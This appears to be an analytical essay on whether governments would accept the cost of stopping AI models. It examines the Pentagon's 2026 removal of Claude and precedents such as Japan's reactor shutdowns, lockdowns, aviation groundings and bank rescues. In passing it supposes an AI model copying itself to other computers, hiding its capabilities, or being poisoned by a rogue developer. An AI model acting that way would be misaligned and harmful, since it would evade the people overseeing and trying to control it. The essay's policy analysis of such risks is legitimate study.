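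Some civilian agencies switched within days. About 100 engineers at the Treasury had been using Claude to write code, and a spokesman told FedScoop that they had moved to other companies' tools "easily". The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reported that the health department directed its staff to ChatGPT and Gemini. The State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data ended 13 months earlier than Claude's, according to Defense One (2026). Going back was also quick, as GSA, which buys technology for the rest of the government, announced that it was restoring Claude after a court paused Trump's directive on March 26.

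The military found it harder. Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, many of whom thought Claude was better than the alternatives. One official said people were now doing some of Claude's work, such as searching large data sets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers complained that they would lose agents they had built. Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows, so it had to rebuild parts of the software as well as replace the model.

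Some staff deliberately delayed the switch. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that people were "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to automate their work. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle. This was reasonable, since anyone who switched quickly might have had to switch back.

Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. But on March 17 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start replacing Claude in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Twenty-five heavy users of AI from five military commands tried the rivals' models, and an official said they objected less than the Pentagon had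 expected. By May 1, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that some were still finalizing the details and that the Pentagon gave no date for making their models available.

The deadline also moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27, but Davies' first memo pushed this to September 2. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), she sent a nearly identical memo on April 2 that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to September 29. The Air Force didn't issue its own order until May 21, when 83 of the 214 days between Hegseth's announcement and the final deadline had passed.

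On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, that Maven had switched "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, the Pentagon said that it had stopped using Claude, but sources told the BBC that some use had continued past the deadline.

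### An order that people carried out slowly

The Pentagon case counts against the fourth premise, that officials won't accept the loss. Officials knew that Claude would be hard to replace but ordered its removal anyway, during a war, and the military then moved most of the work to other models. They acted because of a dispute over contract terms and control of the software, not because they feared a disaster. Such fear might have made them more determined, or it might have divided them more, since they would have had to agree about a danger that nobody had seen.

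Nobody has published a figure for what the removal cost. Michael said the change had "been great", that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that Grok was much faster than both. He had pushed for the change, so he had good reason to praise it. A contractor who spoke to Reuters in March had called Claude "the best" and said that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Both may have been right when they spoke, because AI companies release new models so often that the substitutes probably improved while the Pentagon was preparing to use them.

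The removal also went faster than Saunders' estimate of 12 to 18 months would suggest. About 90% of the classified work moved in 195 days. But his estimate was for replacing a whole system, and putting a new model into an existing system may need less checking.

Six months would be far too slow if a model were copying itself to other computers, but the Pentagon wasn't trying to stop Claude in an emergency. Davies' memo warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", yet the military kept using Claude in Iran, so its leaders evidently didn't expect a catastrophe that month. The Pentagon took 195 days when its leaders had allowed about that long, so we can't tell from this case how long it would have needed if Claude had stopped working on the first day.

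Claude kept running throughout the phase-out, so each office could use it until a replacement was ready, and reluctant staff could put off the change. If Anthropic itself had suddenly switched Claude off, nobody could have delayed, but the analysts would have had to return to Excel the same day, with no approved substitute on the classified networks.

Under Davies' rule on exemptions, the offices that depend most on a model have the best chance of keeping it. This is sensible if the aim is to get away from an unreliable supplier, but not if the model itself is dangerous, so the rule fits the weaker form of the argument.

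### When there is nothing suitable to switch to

The Pentagon was only one customer. If a large provider stopped completely, all its customers would need another model on the same day, and its rivals might not have enough computing power to serve them.

If rivals' data centers are 80% full at the busiest hour, they can take over the work of a provider that handles up to 20% of all requests. If the provider handles 40%, its rivals can handle only 75% of all requests, so a quarter go unanswered. As a very rough comparison, the three largest suppliers of models to British financial firms had an average of about 15% of the supply relationships each in 2024. Rivals could just absorb the work of such a supplier if it had the same share of the computing, but it may not, because a single relationship can involve ten requests a day or ten million.

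Providers and their customers can stretch the capacity. The bank can summarize its documents at three in the morning, when the data centers are less busy. Providers can raise prices or give hospitals priority. A smaller model that needs a third of the computing power per request can answer three times as many requests on the same hardware.

Stopping a provider would also leave its chips idle. TechSpot points out that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply computing for other companies' models. A cloud company could load a rival's model onto the servers that had run the withdrawn one, if the contracts allowed it and the software suited the chips. The shortage might then last days or weeks instead of the years it takes to build new data centers.

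Using several models doesn't guarantee a fallback. Michael now says the Pentagon was wrong to rely on one model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, and wants it to use several. But a bank that uses one company's model to write code and another's to answer customers may have no tested replacement for either, so a survey that counted suppliers would make the bank look safer than it is.

The bank might switch products and discover weeks later that the new one runs on the model the bank was trying to avoid. Breaking Defense warned that military contractors could have similar trouble finding out which of their programs relied on Claude.

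A rival's model is also a poor substitute if it is dangerous for the same reason. Michael worried that a rogue developer at Anthropic might "poison the model" to make it useless to the military. Switching to OpenAI would remove that danger, because it comes from one company's staff. Replacing one model with another would remove very little of the risk if the problem were a flaw in a training method that every company used, or an ability that every model of that generation had, such as planning a cyberattack without help.

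Investigators could run the same tests on the rivals' models, perhaps within hours. If those models failed too, customers would have to switch to the previous generation of models. If they passed, the result would be only partly reassuring.

Going back a generation works well for some tasks and badly for others. Fable 5 returned in July with stricter filters, which pass more requests to the older Opus 4.8. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* (2026) reports that Fable 5's score on one benchmark was about 10 points lower than in June. Scores fell most on tasks that involved monitoring software and hardly changed on those that involved connecting programs. The full gap between the two models may be larger, since Opus 4.8 answered only some of the requests.

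Averages can hide tasks that the older model can't do at all. If a new agent can finish a job that takes a programmer a whole day, and the older one goes wrong after two hours, the older one may be worth much less than a quarter as much, because somebody has to find the mistake. A company that has just reorganized its work around the new ability would probably have to give that work back to programmers.

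The Pentagon's phase-out showed a hint of this problem. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model despite the ban, according to Breaking Defense. Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and outside experts thought it was far ahead of anything else. Michael expected rivals to produce something similar every month or two, but if the reports were right, the agency wasn't willing to wait.

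Several models can also depend on the same cloud company. The eight companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon include Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and some of the others may run their models on those three companies' servers. If the government cut the power to a data center, any backup model that the bank had rented there would stop too.

Stopping all frontier models at once would leave plenty of computing power, because the chips that ran them could run older models instead. Capacity is a problem mainly when one large provider stops and its customers all want an equally good model.

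## Costly shutdowns that societies have accepted

Several times since 2000, governments have accepted a severe loss to avoid an uncertain danger, stopping things that far more people relied on than rely on any AI model today. These cases count against the argument's fourth premise, that people with the authority to stop AI will not accept such a loss.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan and cut power to its cooling systems, and several reactor cores melted. Japan had 54 reactors, and within fourteen months all of them were off. Nuclear power's share of the country's electricity fell from 31% to 2% in two years (Japan Atomic Energy Commission, 2014). Two reactors ran again for about a year, but from September 2013 to August 2015 Japan had no nuclear power.

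The US Energy Information Administration's *Japan restarts first nuclear reactor under new safety rules* (2015) explains that each of Japan's reactors shut down when its next scheduled maintenance came due, and then stayed off. No single order closed them all. Restarting a reactor required approval from a new regulator and the central government, and the consent of the local prefecture. A governor who feared a reactor could therefore keep it off just by withholding consent, which is much easier than ordering a running power station to stop.

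In May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to stop every reactor at its Hamaoka nuclear plant until it had better defenses, such as a seawall. In a transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, Kan cites an official estimate of an 87% chance that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 would strike the area within 30 years. The shutdown had no legal basis, and when a reporter asked about this, Kan answered, "I have simply made a request." Chubu's board agreed within days, although Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Chubu Electric agrees to shut Hamaoka nuke plant* (2011) warned that electricity would be tight in a region where Toyota, Honda and Suzuki had factories.

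Japan made up for the lost electricity by burning more imported gas, oil and coal, and by using less power. The extra fuel cost ¥3.6 trillion ($35.2 billion) in fiscal 2013, the year to March 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan continues to count cost of idled reactors*. That was about 0.7% of Japan's output, or ¥28,000 per person. Households and businesses paid through higher electricity prices, the power companies lost revenue, and government debt rose.

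Supporters of renewable energy thought the official figures were far too high. For fiscal 2014 the government estimated an increase of ¥3.4 trillion, but Wakeyama (2015), in *Is the Shutdown of Nuclear Reactors Really Costing 3.6 Trillion Yen?*, put it at ¥1.8 trillion. The government had assumed that the reactors would have produced 275 terawatt-hours (TWh) and that fossil fuel had replaced all of it. Wakeyama instead counted how much more electricity the main power companies were getting from fossil fuel than before the accident. The increase was only 164 TWh, because people were saving electricity and renewables were producing more.

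Which method is better depends on why people used less electricity. If they would have used less anyway, for example because they were buying more efficient refrigerators, the reactors could have replaced the full 275 TWh of fossil power, as the government assumed. If they cut back only because of the shutdown, Wakeyama's estimate of the fuel bill is more accurate. But in that case the shutdown also left people in hot apartments with the air conditioning off, and neither estimate counts that hardship.

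Wakeyama also calculated that the bill would have been only about ¥1 trillion if fuel had stayed at its 2010 price, but Japan had to pay the higher actual price. When fuel prices fell soon afterwards, the government's estimate dropped to ¥1.3 trillion for fiscal 2016, according to the Renewable Energy Institute (2016).

### Deaths from using less electricity

Going without electricity can also kill people. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) compared deaths with electricity prices and temperatures, and concluded that higher prices led people to heat their homes less, so more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, slightly more than the 1,232 deaths then attributed to the evacuation around Fukushima, and therefore argued that stopping nuclear power had killed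 more people than the accident.

That comparison doesn't tell us whether the shutdown was a mistake. Switching off other reactors couldn't undo the Fukushima accident, so the deaths from the shutdown should be set against the deaths from a second accident, multiplied by its probability. Nobody knows how many people a second accident would have killed or how likely it was. The shutdown was not the only reason prices rose. Fuel became more expensive, and Japan would have had to replace the wrecked plant's electricity even if every other reactor had kept running.

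According to *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023), prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use. Most of the rest seems to have come from government campaigns that urged people to use fans and set their air conditioners no lower than 28°C. Around Tokyo and in the northeast, the average setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer. He and Tanaka compared regions with different savings targets and found more deaths where targets were higher, especially on very hot days. They estimate that the campaigns may have caused almost 7,710 premature deaths a year.

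This makes the shutdown look worse than the price study did. It also suggests many of the deaths were avoidable, since the government could have kept its savings targets for offices and shops while telling old people to stay cool. An AI shutdown could repeat a similar mistake if hospitals and advertising agencies were both told to cut their AI use by 15%.

### Japan accepted a high price

The shutdown threshold gives a rough idea of how cautious Japan was. In 2016 the government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥21.5 trillion. A shutdown that cost ¥3.6 trillion a year and removed all risk of another such accident would be worth its cost only if that risk was above about 17% a year. The Japan Renewable Energy Foundation's *Is the Shutdown of Nuclear Reactors Really Costing 3.6 Trillion Yen?* (2014) puts the cost for the same year as low as ¥1.6 trillion, which would lower the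 threshold to about 7%. Japan had had one such accident in 45 years of commercial nuclear power, a rate of about 2% a year.

The next accident could have been much worse. During the crisis, Kan received a worst-case scenario in which people might have had to leave Tokyo. If such an accident did ten times as much damage, the threshold would fall to 1.7% even with the government's fuel bill. Still, these numbers make it hard to conclude that Japanese officials were too reluctant to bear a loss. They may have accepted a larger loss than the danger justified, which is the opposite of what the fourth premise predicts.

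Reversing the shutdown has been slow. Fifteen reactors had restarted by July 2026, and 18 more could run but lacked permission, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan*. The other 21 have closed permanently. Power Technology's *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026) puts nuclear output at 101 TWh in 2025, just over a third of the level before the accident.

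In 2025, before most of the reactors had restarted, Japan's government dropped its promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power as much as possible, partly because it expects AI data centers to need more electricity. In January 2026 a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, restarted after almost 14 years. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reported that its output was helping the country through a global oil crisis, but that its pools for used fuel would be full in five years. Another reactor there will restart more than a year late because the owner is behind schedule in building a required anti-terrorism facility, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

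Hamaoka has never restarted. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified data on the plant's resistance to earthquakes, the danger Kan had cited. In September the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors, and its president and chairman announced their resignations, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).

### Germany's nuclear exit

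Germany closed all 17 of its nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, though it had no accident of its own. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' working lives in 2010. Within days of the accident, it took the seven oldest offline for three months. Those seven never restarted, and neither did an eighth that was already offline for repairs. That summer parliament voted to close the other nine by the end of 2022. The loss of Russian gas delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

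Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) produced the best-known estimate of the cost in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used a machine-learning program to predict how much each power plant would have produced in every hour if the reactors had kept running. The program learned from records of how plants had responded to demand, fuel prices and the supply of renewable power (emLab, *Out of phase*). The results suggested that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the nuclear electricity, at a cost of about $12 billion a year. Over 70% of this was the value placed on about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The journal version, published in 2022, lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

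One objection is that the comparison assumes Germany would have had the same amount of renewable power with or without the reactors. Supporters of the exit argue that it created much of the political will to build wind and solar farms. If so, Germany would have built fewer of them had it kept its reactors, and the reactors would have saved less coal than estimated. This is plausible, but nobody can check how much wind and solar power Germany would have built without the exit.

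Critics can also question the value placed on a life. The $12 billion implies almost $8 million per death, but air pollution mostly kills old people, so counting lost years of life would give a lower figure. Opponents of nuclear power add that a serious accident in such a crowded country could do enormous damage. Jarvis and colleagues found that even the largest estimates of the avoided accident and waste costs were far below $12 billion.

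The campaign group WePlanet (2026) estimates a higher toll of 24,000 premature deaths by March 2026, about 1,600 a year. The group assumes that fossil fuels, almost entirely coal until 2023, replaced nearly all the lost electricity, whereas Jarvis and colleagues found that imports replaced part of it.

If the first estimate is right, the exit cost each German about $150 a year, with deaths from coal smoke accounting for most of that figure. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reports that electricity customers paid more while most power producers made higher profits. Taxpayers also paid the reactors' owners about €2.4 billion in compensation. No one could identify the people killed by coal smoke, because doctors can't tell which heart attacks it caused. Politicians can tolerate deaths like these for a long time. They would probably find it harder to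 tolerate the death of a patient on the night a hospital's AI was shut off, because reporters would know the patient's name.

### Pandemic lockdowns

In the spring of 2020, governments around the world closed shops, schools and offices to slow the spread of Covid-19, most within a few weeks of each other. In the second quarter, output fell by about 8% in the United States and about 20% in Britain. The American drop was more than a hundred times the loss from the CrowdStrike crash, as a share of quarterly output. World output fell by about 3% over the year.

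Most of the American decline would probably have happened without any orders. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), University of Chicago economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to count visits to more than two million businesses, and compared places within the same local economy that were under different rules. For example, if visits to barbers fell by 60% where barbers had to close and by 50% across the county line, where they could stay open, the order would account for about 10 points of the fall. Across all the businesses, visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal orders accounted for only 7. People had started staying away before the orders came, and stayed away more where more people were dying.

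If output followed the same pattern, the orders reduced a quarter's output by about 1%, and fear of the virus accounted for most of the other 7%. This estimate could understate the effect of government action, because an order in one county can frighten people in the next. But bank records from Scandinavia also suggest that government orders caused only a small part of the decline. Consumer spending fell by about 29% in Denmark, which locked down early, and by about 25% in Sweden, which mostly didn't.

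People would probably be less willing to give up AI out of fear than they were to stay home during the pandemic. Someone who stayed home in April 2020 was less likely to catch the virus that week, even if nobody else stayed home. But if a model might help someone start a war, a bank that stops using it loses money and is no safer than a bank that keeps using it. People might drop a model that stole from their accounts, but the dangers that worry people most would affect users and non-users alike. So a government would have to rely much more on orders than it did in the pandemic.

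Public money made the lockdowns bearable. In Britain the state paid 80% of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, up to £2,500 a month, at a total cost of about £70 billion. By late 2021, governments worldwide had committed about $17 trillion in spending, tax relief, loans and guarantees, according to the International Monetary Fund. This moved the cost from workers and businesses to taxpayers, many of them in the future, but it couldn't make up for the schooling that children missed.

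A lot of work also moved online. Office workers with laptops could do most of their jobs from home, which would have been impossible in 1990. The technology that now makes people dependent on distant data centers therefore helped them get through a shutdown of nearly everything else.

YouGov found that 93% of Britons supported the first Covid lockdown in March 2020, and 85% still supported a new one in January 2021. Compliance seems to have weakened sooner than support. Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio (2021) studied 152 countries and found that strict lockdowns did much less to reduce deaths after about four months, partly because people stopped obeying them. By then people may also have learned to protect themselves without orders, which would make the orders look less effective. China kept the strictest rules for almost three years, then abandoned most of them within weeks of large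 protests in late 2022.

### Three stops in aviation

The fastest of these shutdowns were in aviation. On the morning of September 11, 2001, after hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. Ben Sliney, on his first day as the FAA's national operations manager, gave the order without waiting for permission. About 4,500 aircraft landed, and US airspace was almost empty within two and a half hours.

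The US government grounded civilian flights after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and some airliners were flying again two days later. Congress then gave the airlines $5 billion and offered to guarantee another $10 billion in loans. The $5 billion was meant to cover losses until the end of the year. Many of those losses came from passengers who were now afraid to fly, so the grounding itself cost much less.

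In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull threw a cloud of ash over Europe. Ash can melt inside a jet engine and block it, and in 1982 an ash cloud over Indonesia had stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet before its crew restarted them. Under international guidance, aircraft were to avoid all ash, so national authorities closed most of northern Europe's airspace. Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights. They lost about $1.7 billion in revenue over six days, by their trade association's estimate, and European law also required them to pay for stranded passengers' hotels.

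No aircraft crashed. The airlines soon said the closure was excessive, and British Airways sent up a test flight with its chief executive on board. On the sixth day, Britain's regulator allowed aircraft to fly through thin ash, up to a limit agreed with the engine makers, and flights resumed. The old rule may have been too strict, though a study published the following year found that the ash had been sharp enough to endanger aircraft. But regulators had known for decades that they had no safe limit for ash, and they set one within a week once the closure was costing airlines hundreds of millions of dollars a day. A costly AI shutdown would create similar pressure to relax whatever safety test the model had failed.

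The Boeing 737 MAX resembles a single AI model with competitors. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, after software that relied on one faulty sensor kept pushing its nose down. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

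China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Europe the day after that. The FAA gave in and grounded it on the third day, by which time few other countries still allowed the MAX to fly. The grounding affected fewer than 400 aircraft, and airlines substituted other planes or canceled flights. By January 2020 Boeing expected the grounding to cost it more than $18 billion. American regulators cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020, but Chinese airlines didn't start using it again until 2023.

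### The cases compared

| What stopped | Who decided | How fast | Estimated cost, and who bore it | What replaced it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's reactors, 2011 | National and local governments, case by case | 14 months | ¥1.6–3.6 trillion for fuel in fiscal 2013, paid by customers and power companies; also deaths from heat and cold | Gas, oil, coal and saving electricity | 15 of 54 restarted by July 2026 |
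| Germany's reactors, 2011 | The chancellor's government, then parliament | Seven within days, the last in 2023 | $12 billion a year, over 70% of it deaths from air pollution; later revised to €3–8 billion a year | Coal and imports | Permanent closure |
| Shops, schools and offices, 2020 | National and regional governments | Days to weeks | US output down 8% in a quarter, mostly from fear; taxpayers bore much of it | Work from home, deliveries and public money | Reopened in stages, with new closures |
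| US airspace, 2001 | An FAA manager | 2.5 hours | Part of $5 billion in grants; airlines and taxpayers | Cars, trains and postponed trips | Began to reopen after two days |
| European airspace, 2010 | National aviation authorities | Hours | $1.7 billion in airline revenue | Trains, ferries and postponed trips | Reopened after six days under a looser rule |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | National regulators | Three days after the second crash | Over $18 billion for Boeing, plus airlines' losses | Other aircraft | Back in US service after 21 months |

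### Why people put up with it

In every case, people could see either the harm itself or something that had clearly caused harm before. Television showed the Fukushima explosions and the hospitals in northern Italy. The ash cloud hadn't hurt anyone, but it was visible from space, and pilots remembered what had happened in 1982. Most of the argument over the MAX ended within three days of the second crash. The evidence against an AI model, however, might be a test in which it tried to copy itself to another computer, or a statistical sign that it was hiding its capabilities, and experts could disagree about such evidence for months.

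People also had a substitute or public money to fall back on. Japan had old gas and oil plants it could run harder, and airlines had other aircraft. Losing one AI model would be similar, because other models would remain. Stopping all frontier models would be more like the lockdowns, when governments paid people who couldn't work. But it is harder to decide what to pay a firm whose AI agents have stopped than to cover idle workers' wages, because the firm's payroll may not have changed.

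Most of these shutdowns also had an end people could imagine, such as a cleared sky, repaired software or a vaccine. An AI shutdown might have no such end. If engineers know which flaw made a model dangerous, they can fix it and test the model again. But if a whole generation of models must stay off until somebody proves they are safe, people may not know how to prove it.

People seem to care less about whether a shutdown will end when they have a good substitute for what they lose. Germans accepted the permanent loss of nuclear power because they still had electricity from other sources, whereas few people would have accepted a permanent lockdown. This suggests that a government could keep a single AI model off forever without much opposition, since users could switch to other models, but would need a date or a clear test for ending a shutdown of all frontier models.

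Clear authority made the shutdowns faster, but some happened without it. On September 11, 2001, an FAA manager could clear the sky of civilian flights by about midday because pilots were used to obeying air traffic controllers. Prime Minister Kan had no legal authority to close the Hamaoka nuclear plant, but his public request was hard to refuse eight weeks after the Fukushima disaster. An AI provider might give in to a similar request after a disaster, but probably not before one.

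These shutdowns also gave little advantage to rivals that refused to join. France kept its nuclear reactors when Germany closed its own, but this did not make France a military threat. A government that shut down its country's frontier AI models, however, might worry a great deal about what other countries were doing with theirs.

### Cases chosen because the stop happened

These six cases can't show how often governments stop something dangerous, because the list includes only cases where they did. The table would look the same whether governments had faced only these six dangers since 2000 or a hundred comparable ones and ignored the rest. Dangers that nobody acts on are also harder to find, because they often leave no order or date for a historian to look up. If the disaster never comes, people forget that anyone was worried.

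Fukushima and the MAX both stayed in operation after early warnings. In 2008, engineers working for Fukushima's owner calculated that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 meters, far above the plant's defenses, but the reactors kept running. The FAA kept the MAX flying after estimating that it might crash another 15 times. People didn't believe these estimates until they saw a disaster. The cost of stopping can't explain why officials waited, because the electricity and the aircraft were no easier to replace after the disasters.

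The ash closure is the only one of the six that came before anyone had died from the danger. The authorities didn't have to persuade anyone that the cloud was dangerous, because guidance to avoid ash already existed when the volcano erupted. The closure lasted six days despite the airlines' objections.

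## Cases where dependence delayed or prevented a stop

Governments have also backed away from stopping things that people relied on, or ordered a stop and then taken years to carry it out. In September 2008 the US government let a large investment bank go bankrupt and, after seeing the effects, rescued an even larger insurer less than two days later. A 2020 US law aimed to remove Chinese equipment from small phone networks, but less than half the work was done by mid-2026. The move away from fossil fuels has been even slower.

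### Lehman Brothers and the rescues that followed

When a company can't pay its debts, it normally goes bankrupt, and its lenders lose some of their money. A bank is "too big to fail" if officials protect some of its lenders because they fear an ordinary bankruptcy would do too much damage. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Governmental Rescues of “Too-Big-to-Fail” Financial Institutions* (2010), a preliminary staff report, gives three reasons for that fear. The bank may dominate an important market, other firms may fail if it doesn't repay them, or its failure may frighten people into pulling their money out of similar banks.

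Stopping a bank therefore meant refusing to rescue it. Rescuing it also carried a slow-building danger, which economists call moral hazard. If lenders expect the government to save a bank, they will lend to it cheaply however recklessly it behaves.

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns, and politicians of both parties attacked the decision. By September a larger investment bank, Lehman Brothers, was running out of cash. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson reportedly told colleagues, "I'm being called Mr. Bailout. I can't do it again." Officials failed to find a buyer, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15.

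One fund that had lent Lehman almost $800 million could no longer pay its investors back in full. Investors then rushed to withdraw money from many similar funds, which they had considered almost as safe as cash. By Friday the Treasury was guaranteeing the funds to stop the run.

AIG, an insurer with more than $1 trillion in assets, was also about to run out of cash. It had promised to cover banks' losses on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt. On Monday evening Timothy Geithner, who ran the Fed's New York branch, was still telling bankers that the government would not pay. He says he changed his mind after a conference call at three the next morning, about 25 hours after Lehman filed for bankruptcy. That day the Fed decided to lend AIG $85 billion, and the government got the right to almost 80% of the company.

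The Fed saved AIG but not Lehman. Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke has said that a loan to Lehman would have been illegal because Lehman didn't have enough collateral, meaning assets the Fed could keep if Lehman failed to repay. Ball (2016) rejects this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*. He estimates that Lehman needed about $88 billion to keep going for weeks or months, and had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Fed lending program would have accepted. He thinks officials feared the political reaction to a rescue and underestimated the damage from a bankruptcy. Even on September 16, 2008, three of the Fed's regional presidents praised the decision to let Lehman fail.

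If Ball is right, officials let Lehman fail because they misjudged the damage it would do, and changed their policy once they began to see that damage. If Bernanke is right that they had no choice about Lehman, only the AIG decision shows how much damage they were willing to accept. AIG was also bigger and had closer ties to the banks, so Geithner might have rescued it even if Lehman had survived.

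Eight days after Lehman's bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that investors had had time to protect themselves, since the firm's troubles were well known. Many evidently hadn't done so, perhaps because the rescue of Bear Stearns had led them to expect another. An AI provider's customers might likewise ignore a warning to arrange a fallback if they thought the government would never let the model stop.

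Ten days after Lehman's bankruptcy, regulators closed Washington Mutual, a savings bank with more than $300 billion in assets, and left some of its bondholders unprotected. The next day shares in Wachovia, a larger bank, fell 27%. This time the government offered to help a buyer protect Wachovia's lenders, though the eventual buyer didn't need the help. In October the Treasury agreed to put $125 billion into nine big banks.

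Bernanke later put the chance of a second depression at 80% if AIG had failed, and the government eventually got back more than it had put into AIG and the banks, so these rescues don't show that officials were timid. Letting the firms fail would probably have caused immediate losses, while the danger from rescuing them was years away. If an AI model were about to help someone start a war, officials would face urgent danger whether they shut it down or kept it running, and the events of 2008 are little evidence of which they would choose.

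Banks also benefited financially from the expectation of rescue. In 2009 the rating agency Moody's rated Citibank's debt four steps higher than the bank's own finances justified because it expected the government to help. A higher rating lets a bank borrow more cheaply and grow. An AI provider could benefit similarly if hospitals preferred a model they thought no government would dare to stop. Each new hospital using the model would then make a government less likely to stop it.

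### Living wills and the bank failures of 2023

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments tried to make large banks safe to close. Bernanke wanted regulators to have a credible way to force troubled firms to close, according to Fortune's *Why the Fed saved AIG and not Lehman* (2010). The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law, let regulators wind down big non-bank financial companies without a bankruptcy filing. Large banks had to write "living wills", plans for their own orderly failure. International rules also called for regulators to prepare for "resolution", a process that keeps a failing bank's essential services running while its investors bear the losses.

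The main tool is called bail-in. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans, which it funded with $80 billion from depositors, $15 billion from bondholders and $5 billion from shareholders. It loses $8 billion on bad loans. The shareholders lose their whole $5 billion and the bondholders lose the other $3 billion. Regulators then turn the bondholders' remaining $12 billion into shares. The bank can reopen on Monday with new owners and every deposit intact.

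The Financial Stability Board (2021) concluded that the reforms had made banks sturdier and easier to close. But few banks had gone through resolution by then, so the board relied largely on indirect evidence, such as whether investors behaved as if they could lose money. Commenting on a draft of the board's report, the economist Martin Hellwig argued in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* that too-big-to-fail "is still with us".

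The Swiss bank Credit Suisse was the first big test, in March 2023. Swiss regulators had spent months preparing a bail-in, and regulators abroad were ready to support it. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) reports that Credit Suisse could have reopened on Monday, March 20, with capital worth about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times what regulators require. Instead the government pushed through a sale of the bank to its rival UBS, using an emergency decree to deny shareholders of both banks a vote on the deal. The state promised to cover up to 9 billion Swiss francs of losses, and the central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in loans.

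The Swiss authorities doubted that customers would trust Credit Suisse after a bail-in, and thought a sale more likely to calm the markets. The sale did calm them, and by August the state-backed loans had been repaid and UBS had given up the guarantee. The Financial Stability Board, which wrote the rules for such cases, says the episode shows they are sound, because the authorities had a plan they could have used. That reading is generous, because officials chose a sale even though they had a tested valuation, months of rehearsal and the legal authority to use the plan.

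The American bank failures that spring went differently. Silicon Valley Bank announced a large loss on a Wednesday, and regulators closed it that Friday. They had little planning to draw on, because none of the three banks that failed (Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic) was on the list of globally important banks. Shareholders and unsecured lenders lost money. But the government feared that customers of similar banks would panic, so it used an emergency exception to protect deposits above the usual insurance limit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature.

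Global Relay's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management* reports that Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, called the results in both countries "mixed" because both needed public support. The American cases are more encouraging for anyone who wants to stop an AI provider, because regulators closed the banks within days and customers kept the service they depended on, access to their money.

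### Huawei and ZTE equipment in phone networks

The closest precedent for taking an embedded technology out of a running network is the removal of equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The American, British and other governments feared that China could use the equipment to spy on phone networks or disrupt them. Huawei denies that its products pose a security threat.

American operators that took part in the program had to remove the equipment, and the government agreed to reimburse them. Their approved cost estimates totaled $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction Pays Off Rip-and-Replace*, operators were at first allotted only about 39.5% of their approved costs. Most of the operators were small, and a rural phone company that had to cover the rest itself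 might have closed, leaving its customers without service.

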